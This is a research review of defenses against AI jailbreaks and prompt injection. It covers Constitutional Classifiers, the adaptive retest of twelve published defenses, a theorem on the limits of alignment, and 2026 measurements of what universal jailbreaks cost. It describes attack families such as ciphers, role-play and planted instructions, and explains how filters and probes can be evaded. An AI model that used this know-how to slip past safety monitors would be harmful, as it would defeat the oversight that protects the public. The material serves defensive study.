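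A written rule may protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions when its input is under attack. To test this, researchers told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture. They then used an optimizer with access to the weights to alter the picture and try to make each model repeat that text. They measured the optimizer's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from succeeding.

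| Adversarial training on images | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

These figures were measured after 300 steps of the attack. The rule clearly helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. The researchers also gave the image-reading component of a reasoning model light adversarial training, and longer reasoning then helped the model much more.

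These results suggest that when an attack disrupts the model's understanding, as an optimized image does, written principles work best when added to adversarial training and can't replace it. Text jailbreaks may be different, because a model can usually understand a disguised request well enough to reason about it.

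## Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains from written principles. They are separate language models that read the user's prompt and the main model's answer, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. The main model can still refuse on its own, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Someone without scientific training would need many detailed, correct answers to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on all of them.

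### From a written list to a filter

The constitution here is a list of allowed and forbidden topics. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics are acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed topics include school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. They also include harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because the filter screens only for chemical weapons and the main model's training has to handle other harms.

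Developers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

1. A model trained to help with any request writes prompts on all the topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Language models and simple programs rewrite this material in many ways. They translate it, paraphrase it, put it in the style of known jailbreaks and combine several of these changes.
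3. The developers add a collection of ordinary harmless text.
4. They fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

Including examples of allowed topics also helps a filter catch attacks, and it improved robustness by over 40% in one experiment. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry raises many false alarms, so its developers have to make it less strict, which lets more attacks through.

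The output classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if this probability passes a threshold. Its training loss is

L = λ × L_text + Σ from t = 1 to T of BCE(y, p_t)

- T is the number of tokens in the answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
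- p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens.
- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one.
- L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ is its weight. This term keeps the classifier from straying too far from its original training.

During training, p_t gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. Suppose a harmless answer has 300 tokens, and the classifier wrongly gives the 100th a probability of 0.9. With current estimates, only that token gets a penalty of 2.3. With the highest estimate so far, the 200 tokens after it get the same penalty. This reflects actual use, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

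### How much the filters learn from known attacks

A purely attack-free filter would learn from the written list alone. Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions, and both are hybrids.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
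| Text rewritten in jailbreak styles | Yes | Yes, with more kinds of rewriting |
| Attacks from automated red teaming | Yes | No |
| Effect on ordinary users | Refused about 44% of traffic | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
| Main test | Human red teaming | Fixed set of synthetic jailbreaks |

For the automated red teaming, a language model generated new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and the developers kept the attacks that produced harmful answers. When they used this data, the attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. They left this data out of the improved version because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data less reliable.

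The rewriting step is the more important link to known attacks because it applies to much more of the data. It resembles the training of Dabas and colleagues, who also combined known jailbreak techniques in the hope of covering new ones. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped the classifiers catch more jailbreaks. But those kinds included translation and paraphrasing as well as jailbreak styles, so the results don't show how much the jailbreak styles contributed.

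### Red teaming the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. About 183 of them actively participated. They knew the system's general design but could see only its outputs. They were offered up to $15,000 to find one strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's summary uses the cautious figure of over 3,000.

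None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no person answered more than six across all their reports. One attack that seemed universal depended on a bug that let users see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm.

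Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to illustrate why an attacker's partial success may not be enough. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, and an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step with a fully detailed answer but a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on the best red teamer's results, they assume that the guarded model gives full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, which makes the average chance per step 77%. The attacker would then complete all 50 steps about 0.0002% of the time, compared with 7.7% for an unguarded model. The calculation assumes that attackers can't recover from mistakes by asking again, which real attackers could do, so the actual benefit of the safeguards is probably much smaller.

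The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which is the bigger problem with the result. That strictness alone could explain much of its success, and no company could offer such a filter to ordinary customers.

### The improved version and its static test

Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version on synthetic jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They built the set from published attacks, attacks Anthropic's red teamers had found against earlier filters, and various text transformations. They also held out 5,681 attempts that used only techniques missing from the training data. Some of these were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers.

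The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a result on held-out attacks, while Anthropic's post announcing the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the total as 10,000 synthetic prompts, so the exact denominator is unclear. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

This is good evidence that the filters generalize beyond the exact techniques in their training data. However, the test is static, and the developers set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their dataset as possible within a limit on false alarms. If that tuning used the held-out attempts, they weren't strictly unseen, although the effect was probably small, as with the settings of circuit breakers.

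The output classifier did better on held-out jailbreaks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that only the prompts were new, and the resulting answers could still resemble the harmful answers in the training data. Circuit breakers are meant to have the same advantage. The researchers also suspect that some of the new jailbreaks made the main model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

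The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 ordinary conversations in the sample, and Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant. They affected chemistry questions more, blocking an extra 3.4% of those from real chatbot users and wrongly flagging 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

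Anthropic still faces this problem. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, all its recent frontier models have had filters against chemical and biological misuse. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic published another detailed list of allowed and forbidden uses, and said it knowingly blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin". It later adjusted the model's biology filter, expecting it to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

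### The public challenge and expert testers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

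The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

The most successful techniques included ciphers and role-play. Both were known families of attack, and Anthropic had specifically trained its classifiers to block coded communication. The participants won by adapting familiar techniques to this system, so training a filter on a family of attacks doesn't protect it against every variation.

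Experts with more access did better still. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models to practice on, details of the classifiers' design, and the classifiers' scores, which show an attacker whether a change to a prompt is helping. The testers found universal jailbreaks for several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but restructured the whole system in response to one universal jailbreak.

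### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as it is generated, in the context of the whole conversation. The old system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together.

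Two of the attacks that prompted the change also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who got past the filters with either would have received less reliable help. But the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could damage the model's abilities less.

Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier by giving an ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the input, with no special training. This increased the compute used by the filters by 50%, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

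### A cascade and activation probes

The next version cut this overhead with a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3. If the small one passes 10% of exchanges to the large one, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large classifier every time. These are about the proportions in Anthropic's cascade. With newer models and better engineering as well, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

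The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the main model's activations. At each token t, the probe calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z_t means the exchange looks more harmful. This is only a weighted sum, so it costs almost nothing. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate classifier.

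Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving that harmless beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position by e^z̄, where z̄ is that average. A position with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for treating the beginning as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

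If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers, a probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than two separate classifiers. The best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, nearly as good as the larger classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

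Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its activations. There is little direct evidence for this. An earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warned that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. It added that a cascade may give attackers an easier target, because an exchange that fools the first stage never reaches the second. Attackers with access to a model's weights have used its activations to break circuit breakers, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

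### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack all four systems and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, not attack success rates.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
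|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the redesign, because the old system in this comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic.

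The security figures are less certain because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, red teamers would find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, but two or fewer about a fifth of the time. If the final system were no better than the cascade, they would find at most one vulnerability almost half the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, all of which read answers in context. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate.

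Anthropic also changed the tests. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave red teamers sample questions and grading guides, and paid more for universal attacks. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a fixed credit, which may have led red teamers to send more queries and so lowered the number of vulnerabilities found per query.

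Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but falls well short of showing that none exists. They had found four attacks that got the old system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail. If such attacks turned up at the same rate, 198,000 queries would produce none about a third of the time.

The cascade's results depend heavily on who is attacking. Participants in the reward program found no attack that got the guarded model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

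### What the filter could see

The exchange classifier improved on the old system without special training, so unfamiliarity with a kind of jailbreak does not fully explain the old system's failures. The old output classifier could not see the prompt, and some answers looked harmless without it. More training examples, whether from a written list or from real attacks, would have helped little with those answers.

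A written list therefore solves only part of the problem. With it, developers know which information to block and can add a new topic without waiting for anyone to misuse it. But they also need to know how people will disguise that information and which parts of a conversation the filter needs to read, and Anthropic learned much of that from attackers.

The newer filters may also depend more directly on known attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier, which implies that other red teamers' work had been. Neither paper compares a filter trained on the constitution alone with one also trained on jailbreak styles, as *AttentionSwitch* did for its own defense. Without that comparison under adaptive attack, we can't tell how much of the filters' success comes from the constitution and how much from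 training on known jailbreaks.

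## Twelve published defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Most developers test a defense themselves before publishing it. Anthropic hired outsiders to try to break its classifiers, but few developers do this. Nasr and colleagues tried to break twelve published defenses and presented the results at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. One of them, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped develop StruQ, one of the defenses they broke.

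### Four groups of defenses

Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defenses against jailbreaks. The study tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which the user is honest and a third party plants an instruction for the model. The instruction can be harmless in itself, such as to give a job application the top score, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop the attack.

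- **Prompting.** These defenses add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage that an optimizer has tuned against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model itself.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text with a separate classifier. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is proprietary.
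- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and raises an alarm if the input distracts it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes any of the same actions again, they probably came from a planted instruction.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies an old principle in computer security, keeping commands and data apart. It puts the developer's instructions and the untrusted data into separate channels and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data channel. This cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%. It worked less well against two automated attacks that the model was not trained on. On Llama, TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9%, but GCG's fell only from 97% to 58%.

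Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further in *Meta-SecAlign*. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data of an ordinary example, then train the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the inserted instruction. This training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars.

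### Benchmarks, access and budget

For most of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues used the benchmark from the original paper. They tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench and eight others on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. They tested the remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, each on its own benchmark.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teaming. For each defense, they chose the kinds they thought most likely to work. The reinforcement learning attacks ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case, and the automated search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people took part in the human red teaming, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

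The attackers had different information about the defenses. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper, and the search attacker had access to the filters' confidence scores. The human contestants were not told whether a defense was present and did not know its design, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they adapted to what they saw.

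Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defense could withstand a serious attack, not to measure how much of it an attack needs. They also checked by hand the attacks that were scored as successful, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit errors in the scoring program.

### Static and adaptive success rates

The table's values come from the study's main chart, as transcribed by the software developer Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*. For AgentDojo, the rate is the share of scenarios in which an attack worked. The static column includes some weak automated attacks as well as fixed ones.

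| Group | Defense | Benchmark | Static or weak attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | HarmBench | 0% | 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 8% | 100% |
| | StruQ | AlpacaFarm | 62% | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 5% | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
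| | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 0% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | 0% | 80% |
| | MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

The 0% figure for Model Armor conflicts with the paper's detailed results, where the figure is 28% for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 80% figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, and an undefended model does about as well.

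Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, since the benchmarks and attacks differ. The figures don't establish that Data Sentinel is safer than StruQ, for example. The seven defenses in the next table are easier to compare because they were all tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo against the same automated search. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

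| Defense | Adaptive success rate | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to reduce false alarms to an acceptable level. The two prompting defenses didn't make the agent less useful, but they added almost no security.

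The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, a lower rate than against Gemini with any defense except PIGuard. Spotlighting seemed to help GPT-5 Mini, lowering the rate to 47%. That is some evidence against the paper's conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness, although results varied a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

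Later work found a smaller gap between static and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on two small open-weight models. Static attacks again rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Averaged over the two models, adapting the attacks raised their success rate by 15.8 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the attacker and the model, so the 90% figures don't apply to every case.

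Chen and colleagues now write that their model, Meta SecAlign, "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", citing the retest. In their own adaptive test, the GCG attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared their human red teamers with the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model that both had attacked. The red teamers as a group succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%.

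This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination independently and a single success counted for the whole group, while the search had only one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that could afford many runs of the search might therefore get close to the human result.

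The human attackers were more efficient, however. Some succeeded with as few as 50 queries, and many worked without knowing what they were attacking. A developer who tests a defense only with automated attacks may miss weaknesses that people would find, so Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also attack their own defenses by hand.

### What fifteen rounds add

Jain and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at ICML 2026, tested AI attackers with much smaller budgets. These attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, though some of the rise may come simply from having more attempts. The 15-round range is 7.9–16.8% in another version of the paper. Both versions cover 945 contests, in which three attacker models faced Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model.

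The models had similar averages but very different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against each of the other two models. Each figure comes from only 15 contests, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Three attacker models together found about twice as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker probably understates the risk.

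Simple measures can still help. On six of the scenarios, the researchers expanded the defender's instructions with one paragraph about where each piece of text came from. Attackers then won 70 of 270 contests, down from 110.

### Attacks optimized during training

Nasr and colleagues argue from the failure of the three training defenses that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They say adversarial training has been shown to give meaningful robustness only when it keeps optimizing attacks inside the training loop. Even then, they expect robustness only against the kinds of attack that the optimization covers.

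Their evidence for the positive half of this claim comes from image classifiers, where the defenses that survived the 2018 retests used this kind of training. R2D2's results on language models fit too, since it resisted GCG, the attack used in its training, much better than it resisted PAIR or TAP.

Searching for attacks during training helps only if the search finds attacks like the ones that come later. Data Sentinel's developers, for example, fine-tuned the detector against an optimizing opponent, using a min-max objective, but adaptive attackers still broke it in the retest.

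*SecPO* (2026) applies the recipe to prompt injection, searching for new injections against the model throughout training. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips. SecPO's developers also saved the injections they found, and they report that fine-tuning on this fixed collection still provides significant security. If that held under strong adaptive attack, it would be evidence against Nasr and colleagues' view of fixed datasets.

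The claim is compatible with defenses trained without example attacks. Latent adversarial training uses no jailbreaks, but it optimizes damaging changes to the model's activations inside the training loop, so it has the property that Nasr and colleagues ask for. It's still unclear whether these changes cover what real attackers do, and tests with requests disguised as code suggest that they sometimes don't.

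### Attack-free defenses in the retest

Of the twelve defenses, only Circuit Breakers is among the five main attack-free approaches for language models. The study did not include latent adversarial training, randomized smoothing, pessimistic value estimates or training on written principles. It also left out Constitutional Classifiers, which are much larger than the filters it tested, learn from a written list of topics, and also read the model's answers. The failure of the smaller filters is a reason for concern about Constitutional Classifiers, but it doesn't show that they would fail too.

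Three of the other defenses, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON, are more clearly attack-free because they add fixed instructions or an extra run of the model and involve no training on attack examples. Attacks succeeded against them 89% to 99% of the time, about as often as against the defenses that learned from attacks, so leaving out attack examples evidently gave no protection by itself.

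Nasr and colleagues also skipped a group of defenses because their attacks had almost no chance of breaking them. In "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction can't add an action to the plan. These systems appear to be robust without depending on the model detecting the attack. But they can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as following the instructions in an email from a colleague.

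### Is failure inevitable?

After so many failures, one might suspect that no defense can work. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem to this effect. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

- P gives the probability of every text the model might produce.
- P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one.
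- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make it tiny, but the theorem assumes that it is above zero.

Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the average score of the ill-behaved component, P₋, is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that for each further sentence of text from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ is more than β on average. Finally, it assumes that the model's weights stay fixed during use.

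Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for Llama models and that β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, the ill-behaved component starts with odds of about 1 to 485 million. Each sentence typical of that component multiplies the odds by roughly 22,000, so they are about even after two sentences and 22,000 to 1 in its favor after three. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. If further safety training made α a million times smaller, the formula would give 3.8.

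Having the system write n answers and return the best-behaved one also hardly changes the result, because it adds only a term of log n to the formula. In the example, 1,000 answers add 0.7 sentences. Safety training may even make matters worse in one respect. The researchers estimated that β was about five times higher in a model with safety training than in one without, and they conjecture that such training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out.

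The proof is sound, but one of its assumptions may not hold for real models. Treating the model as a mixture of two components is not a problem, because any distribution can be split in two. Assuming that the components are distinguishable is much more demanding. If a model has learned to answer incriminating text with a refusal, that text is also typical of its well-behaved component and no longer favors the badly behaved one. β could then be close to zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Nobody can extract the real components from a model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. The original model did turn to bad behavior after a few sentences, but they measured traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from accurate instructions for a weapon.

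The theorem also concerns a model on its own, without a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter with limited computing power can detect. The paper describes the models constructed for its main proof as contrived. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report that harmful outputs leveled off above zero as they added more filtering, but they used keywords to identify harm.

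None of these results covers a system that limits what a successful attack can do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works well for a known password, but no short program can recognize every way of explaining how to make a poison.

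### The value of raising an attacker's costs

A defense that can be broken can also be useful if it makes attacks difficult enough. Wolf and colleagues themselves suggest that limiting prompt length might help in theory, because it takes longer prompts to make better-aligned models misbehave. But by their formula, the required length grows so slowly as alignment improves that the limit would have to be very short.

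A more promising approach is to make working prompts harder to find, and the theorem puts no limit on how hard that can be. In the 2025 retest, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in a successful attack from 13 to 46, and Meta SecAlign raised it from 14 to 37 compared with the Llama model it was built on. These medians understate the effort because they leave out the scenarios where the search failed. Even so, 46 queries are very few for a program. Attacks on newer models require more queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when attackers had 150 queries each and 66% at the maximum budget.

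Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He is right about prompt injection in many cases, because an attacker can practice on their own copy of an agent and then plant only the finished text where a victim's agent will read it. The victim's provider may never see the failed attempts. Making attacks harder works better as a defense when the attacker has to experiment on the provider's own system.

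## How deployed models held up in 2026

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of successfully attacking four leading commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, but it broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers usually combine several techniques, such as role-play, a false claim of authority and translation. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which the researchers tried 1,500. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500.

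The researchers used language models to produce 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so they narrowed the field in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
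2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. Any that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain. The second column covers requests without a jailbreak, each repeated ten times, and the last column covers only the random combinations.

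| Model | Direct requests answered | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe until someone tries a jailbreak.

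The average cost is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $5,000 for Gemini and $3,700 for Grok. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This attacker tries each combination on a few requests and checks the promising ones on about 100. The estimated cost, which also allows for near-duplicates among the working combinations, is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The "under $300" figure for Gemini therefore depends on the estimation method, but the models rank the same either way.

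FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two models that held up at more than $14,000, if one exists at all. This figure is a statistical lower bound rather than a measured cost. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work. With 100 million possible combinations, that could still leave up to about 300,000 that work. The lower bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok on biology, so we can't use it to tell which of those defenses is strongest.

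"Held" here means only that no single combination worked on 75% of a domain's requests, so individual harmful answers may still have gotten through. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the jailbroken answers that people identified in a validation sample. A combination that truly worked on 90% of requests might have scored about 69% and fallen below the cutoff. This probably didn't change the result for the top two. When people read 100 answers each from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no jailbroken ones.

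A more serious limitation is that these tests were static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers adjusted in this way. FAR.AI's test used new combinations of mostly public techniques. If Dabas and colleagues are right about how jailbreaks are built, a defense trained on enough of those techniques should do well on that test.

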